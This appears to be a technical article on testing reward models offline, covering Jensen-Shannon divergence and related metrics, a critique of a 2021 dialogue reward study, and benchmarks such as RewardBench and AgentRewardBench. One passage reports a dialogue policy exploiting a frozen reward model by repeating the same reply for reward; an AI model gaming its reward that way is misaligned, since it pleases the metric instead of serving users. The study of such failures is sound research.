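The same quantity has a meaning for anyone who trains classifiers. Log loss is the average of −ln(probability assigned to the true label). The lowest log loss that a classifier can reach from the scores alone equals the remaining uncertainty in nats, here 0.325. Therefore

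JSD in nats = ln 2 − lowest reachable log loss

and 0.693 − 0.325 gives 0.368. To reach this minimum, the classifier must convert a score s into the probability p(s) / (p(s) + q(s)). The reward model's own outputs may be far from these probabilities, so a badly calibrated model can have a high divergence.

This identity also appears in the theory of generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A generator produces artificial samples, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is real. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that for a fixed generator the best discriminator is

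D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data and p_g are the distributions of real and generated samples. They also showed that the discriminator's objective then has the value −ln 4 + 2 × JSD. The objective adds the average log probability of the correct label on real samples to that on generated samples. Dividing by −2 turns it into the average log loss, ln 2 − JSD. If the generator reproduces the data exactly, the divergence is zero and the best discriminator returns 0.5 everywhere, as in the adversarial training of reward models.

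The divergence in that theorem is between the samples, whereas an offline test of a reward model compares their scores. Scoring a sample can't add information about its label, so the divergence between the scores is at most the divergence between the samples. An optimal discriminator's output would preserve the full divergence. A real reward model's scores may have a lower divergence, and the difference is the information about the label lost in scoring. The tester can rarely compute this difference because the divergence between the samples is usually unknown.

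The formula with weights of one half treats the classes equally, whatever their sizes in the test set. A more general version weights P and Q by the class shares. If 5% of the samples are expert samples, the label's entropy is 0.286 bits, and the weighted divergence can't exceed that. Values of the weighted divergence are therefore not comparable between test sets with different class shares.

### Bounds on the lowest possible error

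Lin (1991), in *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*, connected the divergence to classification error. Let e be the lowest error rate of any rule that decides between two equally common classes from the score alone. With the divergence in bits,

¼ (1 − JSD)² ≤ e ≤ ½ (1 − JSD)

For a divergence of 0.531, the bounds on the minimum error rate are 5.5% and 23.5%, and the actual minimum in the example is 10%. Fano's inequality gives a tighter lower bound, which here is exactly 10%. The divergence alone therefore places the best possible accuracy between 76.5% and 90%.

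Because the range is wide, divergence and accuracy can rank two reward models differently. Suppose a second model gives a high score to 60% of expert samples, a low score to 60% of negative samples and the same middle score to everything else. Its divergence is 0.6 bits, higher than the first model's 0.531, but its best accuracy is only 80% because a classifier can do no better than chance on samples with the middle score. The second model never scores a negative sample above an expert one, so it may be the better choice for best-of-n, where a tie does less harm than a wrong preference.

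Lin's bounds cover every decision rule, including rules that accept some low scores and reject some higher ones. The four scores from the two booking contexts (0.9 and 0.4 for expert samples, 0.7 and 0.2 for negatives) give a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 1 bit, the maximum, although no threshold separates them. A rule that accepts 0.4 and 0.9 but rejects 0.2 and 0.7 would make no errors on these samples. That rule would be no use for training a policy, because training always moves the policy towards higher scores.

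### Changes that leave the divergence the same

If the two-score model is reversed, so that it gives a high score to 10% of expert samples and 90% of negative samples, its accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. The divergence stays at 0.531 bits because the formula is symmetric in P and Q, so a score that reliably indicates the wrong class is as informative as one that indicates the right class. A policy trained with the reversed model would learn the wrong behavior, such as offering hotels to people who want trains. A tester who reports the divergence should therefore also report a measure that shows which class scores higher, such as AUC, which the reversal lowers from 0.90 to 0.10.

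Rescaling the scores does not change the divergence either, provided it preserves their order. If a reward model gives every expert sample 0.51 and every negative sample 0.49, the divergence is 1 bit, the same as with scores of 0.99 and 0.01. The size of the gap can matter in reinforcement learning, however. If the developer also penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, 0.02 may be too small to outweigh the penalty.

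The divergence stops rising once the distributions no longer overlap, however far apart they move. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) explains that the best discriminator then returns 1 for all real samples and 0 for all generated ones. Because its output is constant on each group, its gradients may vanish, leaving the generator with no indication of how to improve. Similarly, a reward model that gives every expert sample one score and every negative sample another can pass an offline test perfectly without rewarding a policy for getting closer to expert behaviour.

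Rare errors have little effect on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Crooks shows that for any value of it, the Jeffreys divergence can be arbitrarily large. His construction uses two bins and lets one distribution's probability in one bin approach zero. For instance, if half of the expert samples score high and the share of negative samples that score high falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the Jeffreys divergence doubles from 2.5 to 5.0 bits, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence rises only from 0.306 to 0.311. This difference in error rates could be decisive for best-of-n with a very large n.

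The divergence can reach its maximum even when the reward model's rare errors are the worst possible ones for best-of-n. If 1% of negative samples score above every expert sample and the rest score below every expert sample, the AUC is 0.99, and the divergence is 1 bit because the distributions don't overlap.

Like AUC, the divergence pools samples from all contexts and ignores which negative belongs with which expert sample. Swapping the two negatives in the four-score example would lower pairwise accuracy from 100% to 50% but leave the divergence at 1 bit. How much this matters depends on the data. Landesberg found much weaker agreement within prompts than over all responses. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), where the reward is a language model's estimate of how indistinguishable a response is, the pooled and within-prompt results agree. On four sets of reasoning,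 mathematics and programming tasks, AUC for detecting correct responses ranged from 0.72 to 0.88. In 71.4% to 89.5% of prompts with both correct and incorrect responses, the correct ones had the higher average reward.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

The formula needs two distributions, but a tester has only two lists of scores. The tester usually divides the score range into bins and estimates each bin's probability as its share of the samples. By DeDeo and colleagues' equation, the divergence with fine bins equals the divergence with merged bins plus a term that is never negative, so merging bins can lower the estimate but never raise it. With two bins that meet at 0.5, the four booking scores give a divergence of zero instead of 1 bit, because each bin contains one expert and one negative sample. If the bins are so narrow that each contains at most one sample, the estimate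 is 1 bit even for a model that assigns scores at random.

Fixed bins also make the estimate sensitive to rescaling the scores, although the true divergence isn't. If all the scores lie between 0.45 and 0.55, ten equal bins from 0 to 1 put them into two bins. Stretching the scores to fill all ten bins would probably raise the estimate. A tester can prevent this by choosing bins that each contain the same number of samples from the two classes combined, because the result then depends only on the order of the scores.

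Even with sensible bins, the estimate tends to be too high. Two finite samples from the same distribution almost never have identical histograms, and the formula counts the chance differences as separation. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, describe this problem in nerve cell recordings, where chance differences make a cell appear more informative about a stimulus than it is. The underlying result is that, with r bins and n samples, the estimated entropy (a measure of a distribution's uncertainty) is too low by about (r − 1) / (2n) nats. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) traces this result to work by Miller, Basharin and Harris.

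The bias of the divergence follows from this result. Jensen-Shannon divergence equals the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the two classes. Let N be the total number of samples, half of them in each class:

- The estimated entropy of the mixture uses all N samples and is too low by (r − 1) / (2N).
- The estimated entropy of each class uses N / 2 samples and is too low by (r − 1) / N.
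- The divergence is therefore too high by (r − 1) / N − (r − 1) / (2N) = (r − 1) / (2N) nats.

With 50 bins and 200 samples in total, the formula gives a bias of 49 / 400 = 0.12 nats, or 0.18 bits, when the true divergence is zero. The formula assumes many samples in every bin, but here each class has only two per bin on average. If the scores are spread evenly over the bins, the expected estimate is closer to 0.15 nats. For a test set of 14,744 samples, the size Hou and colleagues used, the bias with 50 bins is only 0.002 nats. In a simulation by Ince and colleagues with 256 possible responses, the bias became negligible once there were at least 32 samples per stimulus for each possible response. The same ratio with 50 score bins would require 1,600 samples in each class.

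Two reward models can have different biases on the same test set because the r in the formula is the number of bins that contain scores. A model that scores almost everything near 0 or 1 will usually have a lower bias than one whose scores span the whole range.

Several methods correct for the bias. The simplest subtracts (r − 1) / (2N) from the estimate. Another repeats the calculation with half and a quarter of the data, fits a curve of the form true value + a/N + b/N², and estimates the true value from the fit. The bootstrap correction of DeDeo and colleagues repeatedly draws new samples from the two histograms and recomputes the divergence. If the original estimate is 0.20 bits and the resampled estimates average 0.26, the correction subtracts the 0.06 added by resampling from the original estimate, which gives 0.14. This method suits test sets with at least as many samples as bins. *Predictable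 Drifts in Collective Cultural Attention* (2025), a study of library loans, used it with 500 resamples and limited each group to its 10,000 most-borrowed books, because the estimates are particularly biased when there are more categories than observations.

A tester who only wants to know whether the reward model separates the classes at all doesn't need to correct the estimate. The tester can shuffle the labels many times, recompute the divergence each time, and check whether the original value is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones. If a negative was made by corrupting an expert sample, the shuffle should only swap labels within that pair. *Detecting dynamical changes in time series by using the Jensen Shannon Divergence* (2017) applies similar reasoning to signals, comparing the divergence between two signals with the fluctuations among many simulated runs of each. Ince and colleagues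 recommend the uncorrected estimate for such tests because corrections add variance and make a real difference harder to detect.

Kernel density estimation replaces the histogram with a smooth curve by placing a bump at each score and adding the bumps together. The width of the bumps matters in the same way as the bin width. Wide bumps blur the two classes together and lower the divergence, while very narrow ones push it towards 1 bit. If many scores are exactly 0 or 1, part of each of their bumps falls outside the possible range. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, used this method to compare explanations of image classifiers. They considered the need to estimate a distribution first to be the main disadvantage of Jensen-Shannon divergence.

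A tester can avoid estimating densities by training a small classifier to predict the label from the score. On new samples, ln 2 minus the classifier's average log loss can't exceed the true divergence, apart from sampling error. This makes it a useful check on a histogram estimate that tends to be too high.

### Total variation, Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Wasserstein and mean margin

Other measures of the difference between two score distributions keep information that Jensen-Shannon divergence discards. Total variation is half the sum of |pᵢ − qᵢ| over the bins. When the two classes are equally likely, the best accuracy any decision rule can reach is exactly (1 + total variation) / 2, so total variation measures achievable accuracy more directly than the divergence does. In *On the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the variation distance for categorical probability distributions*, Corander, Remes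 and Koski derive upper and lower bounds on the divergence from the square of the total variation. Lin's upper bound on the error also implies that the divergence in bits never exceeds the total variation.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest difference between recall and the false-positive rate at any threshold. It covers only single-threshold rules. For the four booking scores it is 0.5, while total variation is 1. The difference is usually absolute, but a one-sided version that counts only thresholds where recall is higher would be zero for the reversed two-score model.

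Wasserstein distance is the average distance by which scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It keeps growing as two non-overlapping distributions move further apart. The mean margin is the average expert score minus the average negative score, so its size shows how far apart the averages are and its sign shows which is higher. If every context has one expert and one negative sample, pooling scores across contexts does not distort the mean margin, because a constant added to both scores in a context cancels out.

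The table applies these measures to the two-score model, with 1 as the high score and 0 as the low score.

| Measure | Original model | Reversed model | Original model, scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Total variation | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| AUC | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
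| Mean margin | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.6 |

Sensitivity to scale can be a disadvantage when comparing models. A preference model's scores have no natural unit, so a model with a mean margin of 1.6 isn't necessarily better than one with a mean margin of 0.8. Dividing each model's margin by the standard deviation of its scores makes the comparison fairer.

The relations between these measures can also help identify which version of the divergence a paper reports. For one pair of networks, Watson and colleagues give a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic of 0.9913 and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.8228. If both figures describe the same values, the total variation is at least 0.9913, the lowest error is at most 0.44%, and the divergence must be at least 0.96 bits. The reported 0.8228 is below that minimum, but it would fit if it were the square root of a divergence in nats, since 0.8228² is 0.677 nats, or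 0.98 bits. Smoothing by the kernel density estimate could also have lowered the reported value.

### Recent work on rewards

Several recent papers on rewards use Jensen-Shannon divergence, mostly for purposes other than testing a reward model's scores. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) uses its equality with mutual information in a proof. *MaD-RL* (2026) uses it as a training objective, rewarding a language model for bringing the distribution of its answers closer to a target distribution. The divergence is at most ln 2, but the reward derived from it for an individual answer has no such limit, so the method needs a condition that keeps the probabilities away from zero.

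*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) trains language models with several rewards at once and uses the divergence to estimate which words of a response matter for which reward. It compares the model's next-word probabilities with and without the information relevant to one reward. Comparing whole distributions also detects cases where probability moves between alternative words while the chosen word's probability stays the same.

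*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to the offline test. It plots the learned reward for correct and incorrect answers on the GSM8K and MMLU-Pro benchmarks and compares the averages with a t-test. Unlike the divergence, the difference in averages shows which class scores higher. But with enough samples, a t-test can find a significant difference between two distributions that overlap almost completely, so its p-value can't replace a measure of separation.

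## A full offline test: the dialogue reward models of 2021

Hou and colleagues scored the same 14,744 samples with six reward models for booking dialogues, one of them from earlier work, and reported accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and Jensen-Shannon divergence for each. They then trained policies with three of the six, so readers can compare the offline results with the policies' performance. The policies were small neural networks, not language models, and chose from 300 fixed actions.

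### Earlier rewards for dialogue

Booking policies usually train on a handcrafted reward. In these experiments, a dialogue earned 80 points for success or −40 for failure, minus one point per turn. The penalty is therefore the same for a good question as for a useless one, and the reward doesn't reflect whether the dialogue went well until it ends. A learned reward can score each action as it happens.

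In *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019) trained a reward model and a policy in alternation, as GAIL does. To check the reward model, they took 1,000 dialogues by the trained policy and compared the total learned reward of the successful and failed ones. The 865 successful dialogues averaged 11.18 and the 135 failed ones −71.62. Successful dialogues should score higher, and on average they did, but two averages don't show how many failed dialogues scored higher than successful ones.

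Alternating training can be unstable, and it limits the developer to algorithms that learn from the policy's latest behaviour. In *Guided Dialogue Policy Learning without Adversarial Learning in the Loop*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2020) therefore trained the discriminator first and then froze it. Most of its negative samples came from a generator network, but some were expert samples with the action replaced. With DQN, an algorithm that can also learn from stored interactions, adding the discriminator's reward to the handcrafted one raised the success rate from 87.0% to 98.5%.

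Li and colleagues examined the reward model's scores. Human dialogues averaged about 0.74, and policies' scores rose during training, even for a policy trained only on the handcrafted reward. Hou and colleagues objected that this was not a thorough evaluation and left unclear whether the model gave correct rewards. They used Li and colleagues' model as the baseline in their own test.

### Domain, act and slot

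The data come from MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,438 human dialogues in which tourists look for restaurants, hotels, trains and other services. In 7,032 of them, the user needs more than one service. The policy receives 392 binary values instead of the dialogue text. These values record, for example, what the user has specified and asked for so far. The policy then chooses an action such as Train-Request-Day, in which "train" is the domain, "request" is the act and "day" is the slot, the piece of information concerned.

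Hou and colleagues scored the three parts of an action separately. A rule splits the action, and an autoencoder, a network that learns compressed descriptions, turns the situation into one description for each part. Three discriminators then estimate the probability that the situation and the domain, act or slot belong together in a human dialogue. These probabilities are y_d, y_a and y_s. The rewards build on each other:

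R_d = y_d

R_a = y_a × σ(τ(R_d + b))

R_s = y_s × σ(τ(R_a + b))

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, which rises from 0 to 1. It works as a gate: if the domain score is low, the act earns little however good it is, and a low act score does the same to the slot. The constant b sets where the gate opens, and τ sets how abruptly. There are two ways to get a single reward from the three levels:

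SeqPrd = R_s

SeqAvg = (R_d + R_a + R_s) / 3

SeqPrd behaves like a product in that one low score at any level brings it close to zero, whereas SeqAvg gives partial credit. The paper's example is an assistant that books a train without asking the user to confirm. The domain is right but the act is wrong, so the assistant should earn only the domain reward.

The table below gives worked examples for three replies to the user who wants a train to Cambridge. The discriminator outputs are invented, as are τ = 10 and b = −0.5, because the paper doesn't give its values.

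| Reply | y_d | y_a | y_s | SeqAvg | SeqPrd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the travel date | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Books a train at once | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Gives a hotel's address | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

SeqAvg and SeqPrd separate the date question from the hotel answer equally well, but SeqAvg gives the premature booking about a third of the full reward, while SeqPrd gives it almost nothing.

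### The test and its results

Hou and colleagues took 7,372 situation-action pairs from the MultiWOZ test set as positives. To make the negatives, they kept each situation and replaced its action with a random one from a different domain. The hotel answer is a negative of this kind, but the premature train booking is not, so the test doesn't include the error on which SeqAvg and SeqPrd differ most.

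The paper reports these results, without stating the threshold:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline from Li and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Domain only | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Act only | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Slot only | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| SeqAvg | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
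| SeqPrd | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 3.73 |

The act and slot rows must refer to the ungated outputs y_a and y_s, because SeqPrd, which is defined as the gated slot reward, has its own row with different values.

The act and slot models score poorly because of how the negatives were made. Hou and colleagues give the example of Train-Inform-Arrive and Hotel-Inform-Arrive, which share both act and slot. If the first is the expert action and the second its corrupted version, the act model receives "inform" in the same situation both times. It therefore gives both the same score and misclassifies one of them at any threshold. The low accuracy doesn't show that the act model evaluates acts poorly.

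For the same reason, the test can't show much benefit from combining the levels. Every negative has the wrong domain, and the domain model alone reaches an accuracy of 0.86. Adding act and slot raises this by one percentage point. These two levels are meant to help catch a wrong act in the right domain, but the test has no such negatives, so it can't show whether they do.

The baseline's accuracy of 0.79 is more informative. Its original training included expert samples with swapped actions, so it should have been trained on negatives like these, provided that Hou and colleagues trained it as published. It still misclassified about a fifth of the samples.

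### Precision and recall are probably exchanged

Because the test set is balanced, precision and recall determine accuracy, so the published figures can be checked for consistency, which the paper doesn't do. The act model's precision of 0.91 and recall of 0.65 imply a false-positive rate of 0.65 × 0.09 / 0.91 = 0.064 and an accuracy of (1 + 0.65 − 0.064) / 2 = 0.79, but the reported accuracy is 0.71. Swapping precision and recall gives a false-positive rate of 0.91 × 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.49 and an accuracy of (1 + 0.91 − 0.49) / 2 = 0.71, which matches the reported value.

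The same calculation for all six models gives:

| Reward model | Reported accuracy | Implied by the columns as printed | Implied after exchanging them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Domain only | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Act only | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Slot only | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| SeqAvg | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| SeqPrd | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

As printed, five of the six rows are inconsistent by more than rounding can explain. All six fit once precision and recall are swapped. The slot model still appears to be off by 0.01, but its precision and recall are given to only two decimals, and a precision of 0.695 with a recall of 0.955 would give an accuracy of 0.768. F1 can't reveal the error because it stays the same when precision and recall are swapped.

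Passing the true labels and the model's predictions to a metric function in the wrong order would have this effect, because it swaps precision and recall but leaves accuracy and F1 unchanged. Nothing in the paper shows whether this happened.

The exchange also makes the act model's results easier to explain. The printed figures imply that it accepts only 6% of the negatives, although many of them have the same act as the expert sample. After the exchange, it accepts 49%, as one would expect from a model that has no information about the domain.

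The correction could change which reward model someone chooses. As printed, the domain model has the highest precision, 0.97, and SeqPrd has the second lowest, 0.87. After the exchange, SeqPrd has the highest precision. The domain model's precision drops to 0.80, and it accepts 24% of the negatives instead of 2%.

Hou and colleagues also report the ratio of true negatives to true positives, which is 0.89 for the baseline. The exchanged columns give 0.87, which rounding can just reconcile with 0.89, while the columns as printed give 1.13. This is weaker evidence for the exchange than the accuracies are, because the printed columns would also give 0.89 if the authors had divided true positives by true negatives. For SeqPrd, the reported ratio of 0.99 fits either reading. For SeqAvg, the reported 0.98 fits neither, since the exchanged columns give 0.92 and the printed ones give 1.08, or 0.93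 if inverted. At least one more figure in the study must therefore be wrong or come from a different calculation.

### The divergences are not Jensen-Shannon divergences

The values for the baseline and SeqPrd exceed the upper bound on Jensen-Shannon divergence. Leaving out the factor of ½ would raise the bound to 2 bits or 1.39 nats, but SeqPrd's 3.73 would still be far above it. The baseline's 1.39 would then be possible in bits. In nats it would be the maximum, which requires distributions that don't overlap, but the paper's histogram shows a large overlap for this model.

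Jeffreys divergence doesn't match the 1.00 reported for SeqAvg, although it has no upper bound and so could explain a value like 3.73. Grouping the scores into two bins, above and below the threshold, can only lower the divergence. With SeqAvg's precision and recall swapped, two bins already give 1.49 nats for the averaged version of Jeffreys divergence and twice that for the summed version. An estimate from smoothed curves could come out lower, but the paper gives no formula and doesn't explain how it turned the scores into distributions.

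Even the order of the divergence values is hard to use. Hou and colleagues say that larger is better, and by that rule the baseline (1.39) separates the classes better than SeqAvg (1.00) or the domain model (0.69), although it makes more errors than both. Later in the paper, they count SeqAvg's lower divergence in its favour and conclude that it gives the most accurate rewards of the three models they trained policies with. The accuracies pass the checks, but the divergence values are best ignored.

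### The policies trained with these rewards

Hou and colleagues added the baseline, SeqAvg and SeqPrd in turn to the handcrafted reward and trained policies with DQN, warm-started DQN and PPO. DQN learns to predict the total future reward of each action and chooses the action with the highest prediction. The warm-started version begins with human dialogues in its training data. PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions directly by following a gradient.

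The policies talked to a simulated user, a program that draws a random goal and pursues it by fixed rules. A dialogue counted as a success if the policy met all the user's requirements. The success rates are averages over ten random seeds:

| Learned reward | Offline accuracy | DQN | Warm-started DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.3% | 67.8% | 86.1% |
| Baseline | 0.79 | 96.4% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
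| SeqAvg | 0.87 | 98.1% | 79.8% | 87.9% |
| SeqPrd | 0.87 | 99.0% | 96.0% | 80.6% |

With DQN, the offline test ranked the rewards roughly correctly. Both new rewards had higher accuracy than the baseline and led to better policies. Training with SeqPrd also converged faster, after about 130,000 turns, which the authors describe as a speed-up of almost 300% over the handcrafted reward alone.

The order changes with PPO. SeqPrd and SeqAvg tie for the highest offline accuracy, but SeqPrd's policy did 5.5 percentage points worse than the policy trained with only the handcrafted reward. SeqAvg produced the best PPO policy, though it beat the handcrafted reward by only 1.8 points, and the table doesn't report the variation between seeds. The baseline added 12 points with DQN and nothing with PPO. Li and colleagues had already noticed that DQN gained more than PPO from the same learned reward.

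SeqAvg and SeqPrd have equal accuracies, but their results differ by 16 points in one direction with the warm-started DQN and by 7 points in the other with PPO. No measure computed from the scores alone could have predicted both results, because the scores are the same whichever algorithm uses them. A tester would also have to know how the algorithm responds to the shape of the reward.

Hou and colleagues suggest that SeqPrd's scores, which cluster near 0 and 1, may make the gradient very steep and PPO's training unstable. For DQN they suggest the opposite problem, that the averaged reward may blur a useful signal. These explanations are plausible but untested. Lowering τ would soften SeqPrd's scores without changing the discriminators, and if the explanation for PPO is right, PPO's results should then improve. However, the handcrafted reward already differs by 120 points between success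 and failure, so it isn't obvious why a learned reward that varies by at most 1 point per turn would make the gradient steep.

The two methods that trained the reward model alongside the policy did worse than PPO with the handcrafted reward alone. GAIL reached 83.2%, and the method of Takanobu and colleagues reached 79.3%. In their own experiments, Takanobu and colleagues had reported 86.5% for their method and 59.1% for PPO with a handcrafted reward. But Li and colleagues point out that the policy in those experiments had about half as many actions and could choose several at once, which makes success easier.

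### One kind of negative, one dataset, one simulated user

An offline test with wrong-domain negatives can expose a poor reward model, but a good result rules out only this one kind of mistake. Many booking mistakes happen within the right domain, such as when an assistant books too early.

The policy results also have limits. Every policy was trained with the handcrafted reward, which directly rewards success, so the experiments only show that a learned reward can help or hinder a policy that already has the true goal in its reward. They leave untested how a policy would behave with the learned reward alone, when a reward model's errors do the most damage. Three learned rewards, two of them tied on accuracy, are also too few to estimate how closely offline accuracy tracks the success of policies.

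All the success rates also depend on one rule-based simulated user, which exchanges coded actions with the policy instead of sentences, so neither side can misunderstand the other's wording. The choice of simulator can matter more than the choice of reward. When Takanobu and colleagues replaced the rule-based user with a neural network trained on data, the success rate of their method fell from 86.5% to 19.7%, and its lead over PPO with a handcrafted reward shrank from 27 points to 1.4. They attribute the drop to the neural simulator, which sometimes gave unreasonable replies, so it doesn't prove that the policy would fail with people. Paid raters who read pairs of dialogues with the rule-based user preferred their policy to PPO on task success in 59 cases out of 100 and preferred PPO in 10. But the raters only read these dialogues and didn't try to book anything themselves.

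Later papers on dialogue rewards don't seem to use the combination of five measures. *Modeling and Benchmarking Spoken Dialogue Rewards with Modality and Colloquialness* (2026) reports pairwise accuracy for a reward model that takes whole spoken conversations as input. In *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?* (2023), Shimoyama, Morimura and colleagues worked with MultiWOZ and judged their rewards only by the policies those rewards produced.

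Shimoyama and colleagues report a failure that the 2021 test could not have detected. They trained a reward model on expert samples alone, froze it, and then trained a policy with it. The policy increasingly produced repetitive dialogues. In their example, the user keeps asking for details of a restaurant and the assistant keeps replying "Would you like to try abc restaurant?" A single such reply can be good and may even occur in the human data, so a test on single actions would count its high score as correct. The problem is rewarding it every time it is repeated. If each repetition earns 0.9, forty turns of it earn 36 points, while a good dialogue of five turns earns at most 5.

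Shimoyama and colleagues stopped the loops by subtracting 30,000 points for any repeated pair of situation and action. The policies of Hou and colleagues had a milder safeguard in the handcrafted reward, which subtracts one point per turn. Neither SeqAvg nor SeqPrd can exceed 1, so an extra turn never brings a net gain. Using either reward without that penalty would remove the protection but leave the reward model's offline scores unchanged.

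## How the choice of negative samples changes the scores

Every measure in an offline test compares a reward model's scores for expert samples with its scores for negatives that the tester chose, so the same model gets a different result with different negatives. In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested over 80 reward models on prompts that each had one chosen and one rejected response. The table gives the pairwise accuracy of three of these models on the Chat Hard section. All rows except the first come from LLMBar, a dataset for testing language models that judge responses.

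| Rejected response | Pairs | ArmoRM | Starling-RM-34B | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated slightly lower than the chosen one | 37 | 86.5% | 91.9% | 67.6% |
| Ordinary worse response | 100 | 93.0% | 91.0% | 71.0% |
| Response to a similar prompt | 134 | 67.9% | 31.3% | 83.6% |
| Response to a similar prompt from GPT-4 | 92 | 77.2% | 39.1% | 62.0% |
| Unhelpful response from GPT-4 | 47 | 66.0% | 76.6% | 46.8% |
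| Misleading response selected by hand | 46 | 69.6% | 47.8% | 71.7% |

Starling's accuracy ranges from 92% to 31%. Guessing would give 50%, so at 31% it usually preferred the response to the wrong prompt. The ranking of the models also changes, with Qwen last in the first two rows and first in the third. The first row has only 37 pairs, and Starling leads ArmoRM there by just two of them, but Starling's drop from 92% to 31% is far too large to be chance.

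In the published version of RewardBench, small reward models scored 100% on some subsets, while the best models scored around 75% on harder ones. Those results are now out of date. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 94% on the whole benchmark.

If a test mixes several types of negative, the overall false-positive rate is a weighted average:

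f = Σ wₖ fₖ

Here wₖ is the share of negatives of type k, and fₖ is the share of that type that the reward model accepts. Suppose the booking assistant's reward model accepts 2% of hotel answers and 40% of premature train bookings. Then f is 5.8% if 90% of the negatives are hotel answers, and 21% if half are. With a recall of 0.9 and classes of equal size, the same reward model has an accuracy of 92% in the first case and 85% in the second. AUC for the pooled negatives is also the weighted average of its values for the separate types. Jensen-Shannon divergence can be lower than that weighted average but can't exceed it.

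### Where negatives come from

The simplest negative to produce is a random swap, which keeps the context and replaces the action with one from elsewhere. Most swaps are too easy to detect, because most replies in a booking log have nothing to do with a given request. In the 2021 dialogue test, recognising the wrong domain was almost enough to identify them. A few swaps produce good behaviour by accident. If the replacement for "What day are you travelling?" comes from another train dialogue, it may be just as good a reply, but the test will count a high score for it as an error.

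A tester can also make a negative sample by keeping the action and swapping the instruction. *CounterAlign* (2026) pairs expert robot actions with instructions that don't match them and trains a discriminator on the result. Each action then appears in both classes, so the discriminator can't separate the classes using the action alone. *CounterAlign* calls the mismatched pairs "negative or unlabeled", presumably because some movements, such as reaching towards a table, suit several instructions.

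Corrupting an expert sample gives harder negatives, and the tester knows exactly where the error is. However, editing leaves traces. If a rule changes "3 + 5 = 8" to "4 + 5 = 8", a reward model can reject the solution because the sum is wrong, without checking it against the problem. A policy that misread the problem would write "4 + 5 = 9", which has no arithmetic error. When a language model writes the corruption, its wording may reveal it.

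Adversarial negatives, which make up much of LLMBar, are cases that someone searched for because they mislead a model. They reveal weaknesses that ordinary samples rarely expose, but accuracy on them doesn't estimate how often a reward model will be wrong in use. If a tester searches 10,000 replies and keeps the 50 that a reward model misjudged, that model's accuracy on those 50 is zero. Another reward model can score higher on the same 50 even if it makes more errors overall.

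Negative samples can also be natural responses that people ranked lower. These contain no traces of editing, but people disagree about how to rank them. According to Lambert and colleagues, annotator disagreement limits accuracy on some older preference datasets to 60–70%. If annotators pick the better response 70% of the time, even a perfect reward model will agree with only 70% of their labels.

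### Failures of real web agents

The most realistic negatives are a policy's own failures, but someone has to identify them. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 attempts at web tasks by agents built on four language models. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning to decide whether each attempt had succeeded. A second annotator repeated the work for one agent on one group of tasks and agreed in 89.3% of cases.

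Lù and colleagues used these labels to test language models that judge whether an attempt succeeded. A developer can use such a judge as a reward model or to filter training data. The table shows five of the evaluators they tested, including the rules that the web benchmarks use to check success.

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% | 75.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% | 74.7% |
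| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% | 75.0% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge | 52.5% | 82.4% | 64.1% |
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67.1% |

Lù and colleagues put precision first because false positives enter the training data. If a developer fine-tunes an agent on the attempts that the GPT-4o judge accepts, about 30 in every 100 are failures, and the agent learns to imitate them. A false negative only removes a usable example. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL have almost the same F1, but 36 in every 100 attempts that Qwen2.5-VL accepts are failures. The rules have higher precision because they are strict. In one task, they reject a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because they accept only the park's name.

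Precision rises with the share of successful attempts, so the GPT-4o judge would have higher precision with more capable agents. Assuming 30% of these attempts succeeded, its precision would be 89% with agents that succeed 60% of the time, if its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same. The judges are built on models from 2024 and early 2025, so judges built on newer models may do better.

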